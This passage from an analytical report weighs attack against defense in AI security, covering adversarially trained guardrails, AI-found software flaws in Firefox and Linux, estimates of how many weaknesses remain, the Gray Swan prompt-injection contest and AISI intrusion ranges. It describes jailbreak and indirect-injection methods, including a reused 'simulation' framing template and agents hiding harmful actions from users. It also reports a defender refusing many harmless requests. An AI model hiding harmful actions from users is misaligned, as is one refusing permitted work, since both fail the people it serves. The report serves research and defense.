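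Most of the models are small, and the ones that learned have between 4 and 14 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues suspect a larger model would notice a delayed attack sooner, but might also be more likely to follow a plausible false instruction. FORK is a partial exception, because its written lessons can be given to any model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, attack success averaged 14.1% across three agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 78.4% without a guardrail. Much of that reduction may come from the stronger guardrail model. In a separate comparison with Sonnet 4.5 and one of the agents, the learned lessons lowered attack success only from 22.8% to 22.1%.

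Automatic judges are another source of error, especially when the attacker trains on their verdicts and can learn to exploit their mistakes. Three of CHASE's researchers scored 100 answers by hand, and their average scores correlated well with the judge's (0.84). CoDeL relied on a small model both to judge attacks and to simulate the tools the agent used. FORK's results are less vulnerable to this error because a program checked whether the harmful change had happened in the simulated accounts and calendars.

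Refusals of harmless requests can make a defender look better than it is. After one cycle, CHASE's defender refused none of 100 everyday requests, but it fully answered only 44% of 250 harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. It fully answered only 8% of harmless questions about games and stories. Its score on a general conversation test also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. The two later cycles improved safety by less and may have made both problems worse.

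Mixing harmless requests into the training can reduce this problem. DARWIN trained its filter on harmful and harmless requests disguised in the same ways, and the filter let through 80% of a difficult set of harmless requests. When trained without harmless examples, it caught more attacks but let through only 25% of that set. CoDeL completed 78% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63% for the model it started from, though some of that improvement probably came from practising on similar tasks.

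Falling attack success is therefore good evidence that a defender has learned to stop the attacker it trained against, provided that the attacker still improves when the defender is frozen. It is much weaker evidence that the defender can stop other attackers. The CHASE and DARWIN defenders did protect against unfamiliar attacks, cutting their measured success by half to three-quarters. This supports the modest case for defense, that each round makes attacks harder or less useful. It doesn't support treating CoDeL's 3.2% as the risk from a capable new attacker.

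Testing the defense against a new attacker after each round could close that gap in the evidence, which more rounds against the same partner can't do. If new attackers with equal skill and budgets did steadily worse against each version, defense would clearly be gaining. The nine-round Go contest comes closest to this test, but it tried a new attacker only against the final defender.

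## Whether the weaknesses run out

If a system has a limited number of weaknesses and each repair removes one for good, patient defenders eventually win, however often attackers succeed along the way. If weaknesses are practically unlimited, or developers create them faster than anyone repairs them, the contest has no end. A falling rate of discovery doesn't show which of these is true, because it could mean either that few weaknesses are left or that the remaining ones are harder to find.

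### How a search runs dry

Suppose a program has N flaws, and a single search, such as a day's work by one team, finds flaw i with chance p_i. If the searches are independent, that flaw survives n of them with chance (1 − p_i)^n. The expected number of flaws still hidden is the sum over all of them:

(1 − p_1)^n + (1 − p_2)^n + … + (1 − p_N)^n.

If every flaw had the same chance p of being found in a search, the number of hidden flaws and the number of new finds would shrink at the same rate, and defenders could estimate the first from the second. But some real flaws are harder to find than others. For example, a hypothetical program might have 20 easy flaws, each with a 20% chance of being found in any one search, and 200 hard ones, each with a 0.2% chance.

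| Searches so far | Easy flaws still hidden | Hard flaws still hidden | New flaws the next search finds, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 200 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 196 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 192 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0 | 164 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 27 | 0.05 |

After 20 searches, 87% of the program's flaws remain, even though the yield has dropped by 90% and the program might seem nearly clean. Removing 95% of the flaws takes about 1,450 searches, but the yield barely changes between searches 20 and 100, so the supply might seem endless during that stretch.

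A better tool can make any estimate based on past yields wrong. If somebody invents a tool after the 20th search, and it has a 10% chance of finding each hard flaw, its first use finds about 19 new flaws, more than four times as many as the first search did. Alex Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, says in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that this happens repeatedly in software security. People assume they will keep finding flaws at the same rate, and then a new method shows that there were far more than anyone thought. Gaynor remembers this happening when fuzzers became good, and thinks it has now happened again with AI.

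### Estimating the total from overlap

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a real program, because nobody knows how many flaws it has or how hard each one is to find. (DARPA could report what share of the flaws teams found in its AI Cyber Challenge because the organisers had planted them.) But two independent searches of the same program can be used to estimate the number of flaws. Suppose team A finds 60 flaws and team B finds 50, including 30 that A also found. B has found half of A's flaws. If B is equally good at finding the others, its 50 flaws are half of the total, so the program has about 100. If the teams find a and b flaws, with m in common, the estimate is ab/m. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

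The estimate is too low if some flaws are easier to find than others, because both teams find the easy ones. Suppose two teams each make ten searches of the program in the table. On average, each finds 18 easy flaws and 4 hard ones, and both find 16 of the same flaws, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is 22 × 22 / 16, or about 30, when the true total is 220.

The general reason is short. Write q_i for the chance that a team finds flaw i, and assume it is the same for both teams. Each team expects to find Σq_i flaws, and they expect to share Σq_i². The estimate therefore comes out near

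(Σq_i)² / Σq_i²,

which is never more than N and equals N only if every flaw is equally easy to find (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Teams with different specialities can produce the opposite error. If one searches only the networking code and the other only the graphics code, they share no finds at all and the estimate is infinite.

Different people searching with language models probably find many of the same flaws. Valsorda, a software engineer, observes that many flaws are "shallow" to these models, so a maintainer who ignores one poor report can expect someone else to find the same flaw with a model and report it. A maintainer who keeps getting the same reports might conclude that few flaws are left, when the models are just finding the same easy ones.

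The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, provides a rough example. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system of AI agents that validated 948 kernel flaws in one run and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed. If outsiders had found that third independently, the overlap formula suggests they knew about roughly a third of all the kernel's flaws of this kind. Their true share was probably smaller, since the flaws both sides found were presumably easier to find.

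### The argument that software flaws are finite

In *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026), Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, makes the most confident case that AI will let software makers find every flaw. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) Mozilla argues that attackers have had the advantage because expert humans could find some flaws that automated tools couldn't. An attacker could put months of expert work into finding one flaw, but no defender could do that much work on every part of a browser. If a machine can find whatever an expert can, all flaws become easy to find and the attacker's advantage shrinks.

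This argument also depends on the number of flaws being limited. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" because people designed Firefox in modules they could reason about, which limits how complicated its flaws can be. Its engineers had seen no kind of flaw that humans could find but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview couldn't, and no AI-found flaw that was beyond an elite human researcher. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, as long as they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

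This confidence rested on real repairs. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April flaws in a single project, and outsiders reported 41. Mozilla's staff found the other 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third with older techniques such as fuzzing. Some of the flaws had been in the code for 15 or 20 years, so they must have survived many searches.

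Mozilla acknowledged in May that it hadn't found all of Firefox's hidden flaws, and later searches have found many more. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported 167 security fixes in one October release. In November, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reported 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws. Of the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found, 180 were high-severity. The drop from 180 to 81 fits a shrinking supply, but it means little without knowing how much computing each search used.

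The 81 could be old flaws that Mythos Preview missed, which would mean that the April search was less thorough than it seemed. They could also be new flaws that developers had added since April, in which case Firefox would need continual searching however thorough each search is. Checking when developers wrote the faulty code would show whether each flaw was old or new.

So far, the number of flaws found has depended heavily on which model was used. Anthropic reports that its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, shortly before Mythos Preview found 271. On Linux, an earlier OpenAI model produced working attacks on 166 flaws with the same set-up that later produced 948, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). These results are compatible with a finite total, but they count against the idea that the flaws will soon run out. A program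 in which one model can no longer find flaws may still have hundreds that the next model will find. In practice, defenders only need to find the flaws that attackers' tools can find, before the attackers do.

### New code and unfinished repairs

The main reply to Mozilla is that programs keep changing. Suppose each release adds c new flaws, and between releases the developers find and fix a fraction f of all the hidden ones. The number of hidden flaws then settles where gains and losses balance, at

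c / f.

With 20 new flaws per release and 10% of hidden flaws fixed, the number of hidden flaws settles at 200. If AI raises the share fixed to 50%, the number falls to 40. But if the developers also use AI to write code five times as fast, with as many flaws per line as before, each release adds 100 new flaws and the number returns to 200. In a footnote, Mozilla mentions the related risk that greater use of AI in development could make programs too complex for people to understand. Their flaws could then become more complex at least as fast as tools get better at finding them.

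Josh Aas accepts both halves of this in Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026). He guesses that projects with enough money and motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing flaws by the end of 2026. But they couldn't confirm that no flaws remained, and would struggle to stay free of them, because any change, even a fix, can introduce a new one. He advises developers to have AI models review all new code, which would lower c as well as raise f. Mozilla also planned to do this. Aas expects most projects that lack the means or the will for such work to become extremely vulnerable.

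Firefox's developers now spend 27% of their engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 flaws in June. If Mozilla is right that the flaws are finite and that AI can find them all, Firefox's share should fall once the old flaws are fixed. If it stays high for years, new flaws are probably replacing the old ones.

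Finding a flaw also doesn't remove it. InternetUA reports that OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working attacks for 948, and that the company passed 304 critical findings to the kernel's developers. People still have to check each report and proposed patch. In the model, an unfixed flaw counts as hidden even if somebody has recorded it, and it becomes more dangerous if that record leaks.

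Gaynor thinks fixing flaws one at a time is the wrong approach. He once helped a team whose old program was full of flaws, more than 90% of them of just two kinds. One kind came from building database queries carelessly. The team wrote a single safe function for building queries, moved every query to it and added an automatic check that rejected any other method. This fixed thousands of flaws within a week or two and stopped them from coming back. By his count, similar measures would work against six of the ten leading causes of the flaws that attackers were known to have exploited in 2025.

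Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, which confines code from websites, several times by tampering with certain shared objects. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case. When its staff later read the logs of their AI searches for flaws, they saw that the models had repeatedly tried this route and failed. A repair like this removes many flaws at once, including ones nobody has found yet, so it helps even when the total number of flaws is unknown.

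### What the public counts can show

Recorded software flaws have multiplied across the industry. By mid-November, the year's total in the public register had passed 100,000, Abdullahi reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) shows monthly disclosures rising from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. These figures count only flaws that people have found, so they would rise if AI were emptying old programs of flaws, but also if AI-written programs were full of new ones.

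Changes in record-keeping account for part of the rise. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026), written by two members of Firefox's security team, explains that Mozilla used to group the memory flaws it found itself into a few entries and now publishes each one separately. One April release listed 316 flaws under three entries, which could become 316 entries under the new practice. The newsletter adds that software makers don't have to register flaws they discover internally, so the counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

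Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that are found. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers had exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. If disclosures averaged 8,000 a month, those 141 were about 0.2% of the total. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, puts the share at about 1% for flaws that AI discovered, though companies differ in what they count as exploitation.

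Google's researchers attribute the growth in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly using serious flaws that already had patches, not to a large number of zero-days. Finding every unknown flaw in a program would not prevent these attacks, which depend on how fast users install patches.

### A contest with no slowdown

Contests over language models also produce records of successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published one in March 2026, from an edition of the Gray Swan arena. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final message.

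Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which participants broke in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used ordinary software tools (4.8%) than against those that operated a computer screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). The organisers had asked developers to switch off any extra filters, so these rates describe the models and may not apply to products built on them.

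For every model, the number of successful attacks rose nearly linearly with the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues conclude from this that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained pressure. That is fair, but the trend doesn't show how many weaknesses a model has. No developer repaired a model during the contest, so an attack that worked once could work again. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, then n attempts produce about rn successes, whether the model has one weakness or ten thousand. A plot of the number of different weaknesses found so far, by contrast, would flatten as they ran out.

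Participants reused attacks. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but changing one word was enough for an attack to count again. One person succeeded 63 times across 9 models and 21 scenarios with a single template, which presents the situation as a simulation, making only small changes of wording. For several models the line got steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because somebody had found a good strategy and kept using it.

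Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus. The robust models seem to have lost many of the weaknesses that other models still have, and their remaining weaknesses seem to be widely shared. These figures may overstate the overlap, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next.

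The same attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But the attack set was static, and nobody in the contest had searched Gemini 3 Pro for weaknesses of its own.

Gray Swan held further editions later in 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, which keeps the contest up to date but makes it hard to tell whether weaknesses are running out. A drop in the attack success rate between editions could reflect better models, harder scenarios or different participants. To measure this, the organisers would have to keep some scenarios, let developers repair the same model between editions, and count how many of the later successes used a new kind of attack.

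### Counting a language model's weaknesses

That count requires deciding when two attacks are the same. In ordinary software, attacks can be roughly grouped by the repair that stops them. If changing one piece of code stops a thousand different inputs from crashing a program, all thousand exploited the same flaw. Attacks on a language model can't be grouped this way because the model has no faulty line of code to change.

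An overlap estimate depends heavily on how finely the submissions are grouped. In the contest's own analysis, Dziemian and colleagues used an AI model to label the submissions, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions of strategies. They grouped these by similarity into nearly 1,000 clusters, then merged those into 27. Two teams would rarely match on the finest descriptions, so the estimated total number of weaknesses would be enormous. With only 27 broad strategies, the teams would match on almost all of them, and the weaknesses would seem nearly exhausted.

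Weaknesses in language models are also a matter of degree. When the organisers repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Even against the Claude and GPT models, which were among the more consistent, repeated attacks worked only somewhat more than half the time. If a repair cut an attack's chance of working from 60% to 5%, it wouldn't be clear whether that weakness should still be on the list.

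Nobody could check every possible input, even though the number is finite. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible messages of 100 words.

One could still count weaknesses by repairs, treating two attacks as one weakness if training against the first also stops the second. By that standard, the weaknesses seem to be many but not endless. The CHASE defender that trained only on PAIR's attacks gained little protection against another method, but DARWIN's filter, which trained on a wider variety, roughly halved the success of kinds of attack it had not trained on. The count would depend on how the defender trains, but developers could at least use it to judge how much work was left.

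Some weaknesses lie outside the model. If a forged approval looks exactly like a real one, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument, no training can remove the problem. Requiring the user's confirmation can remove it, as can designing the agent so that outside text cannot change what it does. Like Gaynor's safe function, these measures block a whole class of attacks without anyone having to list them.

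Developers can also estimate how often attackers still find something new, without knowing the total number of weaknesses. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method for this. The chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds that have succeeded exactly once, divided by the total number of successes. If 1,000 successes fell into 40 kinds, 5 of which had appeared only once, that chance would be about 0.5%. The estimate still depends on how the attacks are grouped, and it holds only for attackers like those who produced the data. Linux's flaws would have seemed much closer to running out to someone using the model that could exploit 166 of them than to someone using the one that could exploit 948.

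## Whether AI players help attack or defense more

A better model helps whoever runs it. The AI agents that built working attacks on 948 Linux flaws also generated patches for those flaws, but a criminal group with the same agents could have kept the attacks and discarded the patches. AI makes skilled work cheaper for both sides, so people disagree about which side benefits more.

People who think AI helps attackers more argue that a failed attack costs little. Suppose an AI agent costs $170 a run and gets into one company in a hundred. Each break-in costs $17,000 on average, which a ransom could easily cover, and the 99 failures may have no consequences. Defenders can tolerate far fewer errors. If an agent that repairs software takes down an important service once in every hundred repairs, a company that makes 1,000 repairs a year has ten outages, so people have to check the agent's work.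 That uses up part of what the company saved by using the agent.

Those who think defenders gain more reply that a software maker has the source code, can search a program for flaws before releasing it, and can often try a new AI model before attackers do. One repair also protects every customer who installs it.

### How cheaper searches can favour either side

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each search has a 1% chance of finding any particular one. Attackers and defenders make n searches each, and defenders immediately repair every flaw they find. On average, the number of flaws that attackers have found and defenders have missed is

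100 × 0.99^n × (1 − 0.99^n).

The last column below assumes that having the source code doubles the defenders' chance to 2% per search.

| Searches by each side | Flaws only attackers have found | Same, with better searches by defenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 23.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

In Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. AI could produce the same pattern by making it cheaper to search for flaws. If the cost of a search falls to a tenth, rivals who could afford 10 searches each can now run 100, and the number of flaws attackers can use nearly triples. If the rivals could already afford 100 searches each, they can now run 1,000, and that number falls almost to zero.

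The calculation overstates how well defenders do, because it assumes instant repairs and no new code. A backlog of unfixed flaws, or a steady supply of new ones, could keep a program from ever reaching the bottom row. Browser makers may be getting close to that row. A small firm running old, unmaintained software is probably near the top row, where cheaper searching makes things worse.

### AI entrants in hacking contests

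Large contests between AI and human teams began in the spring of 2025, when the nonprofit Palisade Research organised AI tracks at two puzzle-style events. One event had about 400 teams, 20 challenges and a 48-hour limit. Four of the seven AI teams solved 19 challenges, which put them in the top 5%. The other event had about 8,000 teams and 62 challenges. The best AI team solved 20, which put it in the top 10%.

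Later in 2025, GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest contests, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. The teams just above and below it ranked third and seventh in the world.

In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and to teams using AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results, which the company published in August 2026. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of those without, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio fell to 1.69. The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster, but a human-only team finished all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team finished 32.

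If AI caused these gaps, it helped average teams more than excellent ones. There would then be many more competent attackers, but the best ones wouldn't be much more dangerous. Understaffed defenders could gain in the same way. But the comparison can't establish the cause. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its findings don't show AI made teams perform better.

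In July 2026, an AI entrant reached the final of Codegate, a major South Korean hacking contest, for the first time. The event drew 3,333 people from 88 countries, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). The AI came 18th in the general division, and some observers concluded that it still couldn't match human strategy and judgment on complex problems. But 유 also reports that skill in combining several AI models helped decide who won. The AI therefore lost to people who also used AI, so its rank is weak evidence of how it would have done against people working alone.

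Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, an annual contest for company teams, had the same mixture. Teams registered 93 AI agent accounts, and 46 were active. Agents made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points, about 1.7 times their share. They appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams but only 16 of the next 75. Teams that were already strong may have been more likely to adopt agents.

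### Whether the contests still measure human skill

The median solve in the Hack The Box benchmark came 26 hours into the contest in 2024, but after 13.8 hours in 2026. Two teams completed every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. Pogorelec notes that the challenges, the entrants and their tools all changed, so the faster times don't show that anyone became more skilled.

Haris Pylarinos, the chief executive of Hack The Box, says AI appears most often "alongside some of the strongest practitioners, not instead of them", and that human judgment and hands-on skill matter more as agents improve. His company sells training in those skills, so he has an interest in saying this. Other hosts are less sure that the format will survive. In an October 2026 podcast episode titled *Three Flags and a Funeral*, the security firm TrustedSec had people who both run and enter contests discuss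 whether AI would end capture-the-flag or just change it.

When some competitors use AI agents and others don't, the scoreboard now measures how well each team directs its AI as well as how well its members can hack. The scores still help predict what attackers can do, since attackers will use AI too. They are much less useful for comparing human attackers from year to year, or for judging whether defenses have become harder to break.

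### The Institute's test networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models without a human team. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that an attacker has to work through machine by machine. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

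Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that range in April 2026. AISI later tested a newer version, which also completed a second range, Cooling Tower. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The earlier ranges had a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy had no planted route in and followed many recommended defensive practices.

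| Range | Model | Runs solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built or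 repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

OpenAI's models had their cyber safeguards switched off for these tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

The lack of a security team matters a great deal when an attack lasts many hours. Suppose a team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour. A 42.6-hour attack would then have a 1% chance of going unnoticed, and a 15.4-hour attack would have a 20% chance. Most of the runs would have failed, but the newer model's speed would have made it about 18 times as likely to escape notice. Real detection rates could be far higher or lower, and AISI's test wasn't designed to measure them.

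### A record made mostly of attacks

Nearly all of these contests and tests score only attack. The puzzle-style events award points for flags, and the ranges count steps towards a break-in. The security company Irregular tests models on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, but also sets only attack tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy tasks rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on medium tasks from 15% to 30%.

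Each new model therefore adds another point to a rising curve for attack, while defense has no comparable curve. The tests would have looked the same if defense had improved twice as fast, so they can't show that attack is pulling ahead. Some of the skills they measure also help defense, because a software maker has to find a flaw before fixing it.

AI can also help attackers more than defenders, because a model that finds flaws well may be bad at the rest of a defender's job, such as keeping services running during a repair. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* found in 2025 that models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but only 20% to 40% in scenarios where they had to attack and defend at once. In the 23-match study from the same year, defending agents lost their lead over attackers once a patch counted as successful only if it also left every service working. DARPA's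 automated patching contest scored repairs, but no attacker tried to get around the patches. Newer models have far surpassed the ones used in all three.

### What more computing power buys each side

Experiments on language models have compared attack and defense more directly, though the attacks targeted the models themselves rather than computer networks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the model and the computing power used to attack it and to train it to resist. Their main tests used text classifiers, such as spam filters, ranging from millions of parameters to more than ten billion.

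Bigger models weren't consistently harder to fool unless they had been trained on attacks. With that training, bigger models learned from fewer examples, but each example took so much more computing that they used more in total. The attack success rate rose smoothly as attackers used more computing, whether or not the model had been trained on attacks.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much extra computing an attacker needs to cancel out extra training. In every model they studied, attackers could keep up while increasing their computing by a smaller proportion than the defender did. In a hypothetical case where the attacker's computing must grow with the square root of the defender's, a defender who uses 100 times as much computing for training forces the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

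That favours attack, but larger trained models started from a stronger position, which Howe and colleagues think might give defense the advantage in the long run. Defense could also be affordable even when its costs grow proportionally faster, because a developer trains a model once for all its users, while an attacker may have to pay again for each new target.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) compared attackers and targets by capability rather than computing power. Language models tried to jailbreak one another in more than 500 pairings, after the researchers removed the attackers' tendency to refuse. More capable models were better attackers, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

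Their formula uses each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Write A for the attacker's score, T for the target's, S for the attack success rate, and logit(x) for ln(x / (1 − x)). For a given target,

logit(S) = k × [logit(A) − logit(T)] + b,

where k and b are constants fitted to the results. With made-up values of k = 2 and b = 0, an attacker that scores 70% would succeed 25% of the time against a target that scores 80%. If the scores were the other way round, it would succeed 75% of the time.

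If this pattern continues, people will succeed less often at jailbreaking new models, because models will improve while human ability stays roughly fixed. Even a strong model will get easier to break every month if its developer leaves it unchanged after release, because better attackers will keep appearing.

Results from 2026 suggest that success depends on more than general ability. MAGIC's attacker, which its developers had trained specifically to write jailbreaks, usually succeeded against GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 is almost certainly far more capable overall. It succeeded only about half as often against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Specialised training can apparently make up for a large gap in ability, and developers' safeguards differ in ways that a test of general knowledge can't measure.

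### The head start from closed models

Defenders who get the best models first have an advantage until attackers get something as good. The developer of a closed model can block dangerous requests and ban users. An attacker can avoid both by downloading an open-weight model, removing its safeguards and running it privately. The defenders' head start therefore lasts roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

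In July 2026, AISI matched each open-weight model with closed models that had similar scores and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from February. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched a closed model from November 2025. This put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

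In October, the research group Epoch AI used its own index of cyber ability to estimate that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached that figure for GLM-5.3, then the highest-scoring open-weight model. Because the tests differ, this isn't evidence that the gap is widening. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held", because an open-weight model from the autumn matched a closed one from June on three new ranges.

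Uren (2026) argued in a June newsletter that open-weight models had caught up with closed ones, which made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

A lag in months also implies a difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, open-weight models that lag by six and a half months can handle tasks about 38% as long as those the best closed models can handle. Two closed models have since exceeded the trend, so the difference may have been larger at times.

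Low prices partly make up for lower ability. A full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with the closed models that AISI compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with a closed model. The extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

Whether six or seven months is enough depends on how defenders use the time. Suppose a software maker needs 30 days to find a flaw with a new closed model and 30 more to write and release a patch. If customers then take 87 days to install it, Moody's median for exploited flaws, the whole process takes 147 days. A lag of six and a half months, or about 198 days, leaves 51 days to spare. A lag of four months, or about 122 days, leaves customers exposed for 25 days. Because 87 days is a median, half the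 installations take longer.

The head start is also shorter for flaws that defenders have already repaired. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code before shipping the update to users, and attackers can work out the flaw by reading the fix. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM 5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. An open-weight model that couldn't have found a flaw by itself may still be able to exploit it once a better model has helped somebody fix it. When defenders find flaws faster, attackers therefore get more openings, unless updates also reach users faster.

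### Missing measurements of defense

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a test with the same AI models on both sides. AISI's ranges could host one, with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each playing both attacker and security team on equal budgets. Pairing every attacker with every defender would show whether an upgrade helps the attacker or the defender more when the other side keeps its old model. It would also show what happens when both sides upgrade, which is closer to what most organisations will face.

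Such a test would have to measure how often the defending model detects an intruder, how quickly it responds, and how often it locks out legitimate staff or stops a service. A defender that shuts down the network at every alert would never lose to an attacker, but no company would use it.

Researchers need a task-length estimate for repair like the one AISI makes for hacking. They could measure the longest repair job that a model completes reliably, counting a repair as successful only if the flaw is gone, the program still works and a new attacker can't get around the patch. If that length were doubling more slowly than every 4.7 months, attackers would be gaining from AI even while automated patching improved.

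The record also lacks data on what defenders achieve during the head start. Epoch AI and AISI estimate only how long it lasts. For serious flaws found with a new closed model, software makers could publish the share that most users had patched by the time an open-weight model could find them. A six-month lead helps defenders far more if users patch 90% of those flaws in that time than if they patch 20%.

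## What the contests imply for testing the security of AI systems

A developer deciding whether to release an AI agent wants to know how often real attackers will succeed against it and how much they will have to spend, but a contest measures only how often its entrants succeeded under its rules. Some differences between contests and real use make an agent look less secure than it is, and others make it look more secure.

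### From a contest to real use

Contest entrants usually know far more about their target than a criminal who emails a stranger. The criminal can't tell what the stranger's AI assistant will be doing when it reads the message. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test with the same limitation. An attack program prepares an injection, and Google scores it on varied conversations that the program has never seen. To score well, the same text has to work in many of them, which is harder than making it work in one.

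Entrants also face no penalty for failed attempts, and contests often leave out safeguards that a product would have. *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its tests of Claude Fable 5.1, shows how much those safeguards can matter. Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, hijacked Claude Opus 5 on 2.68% of attempts in coding tasks. The rate fell to 0.39% when Anthropic switched on probes that check incoming material for injections.

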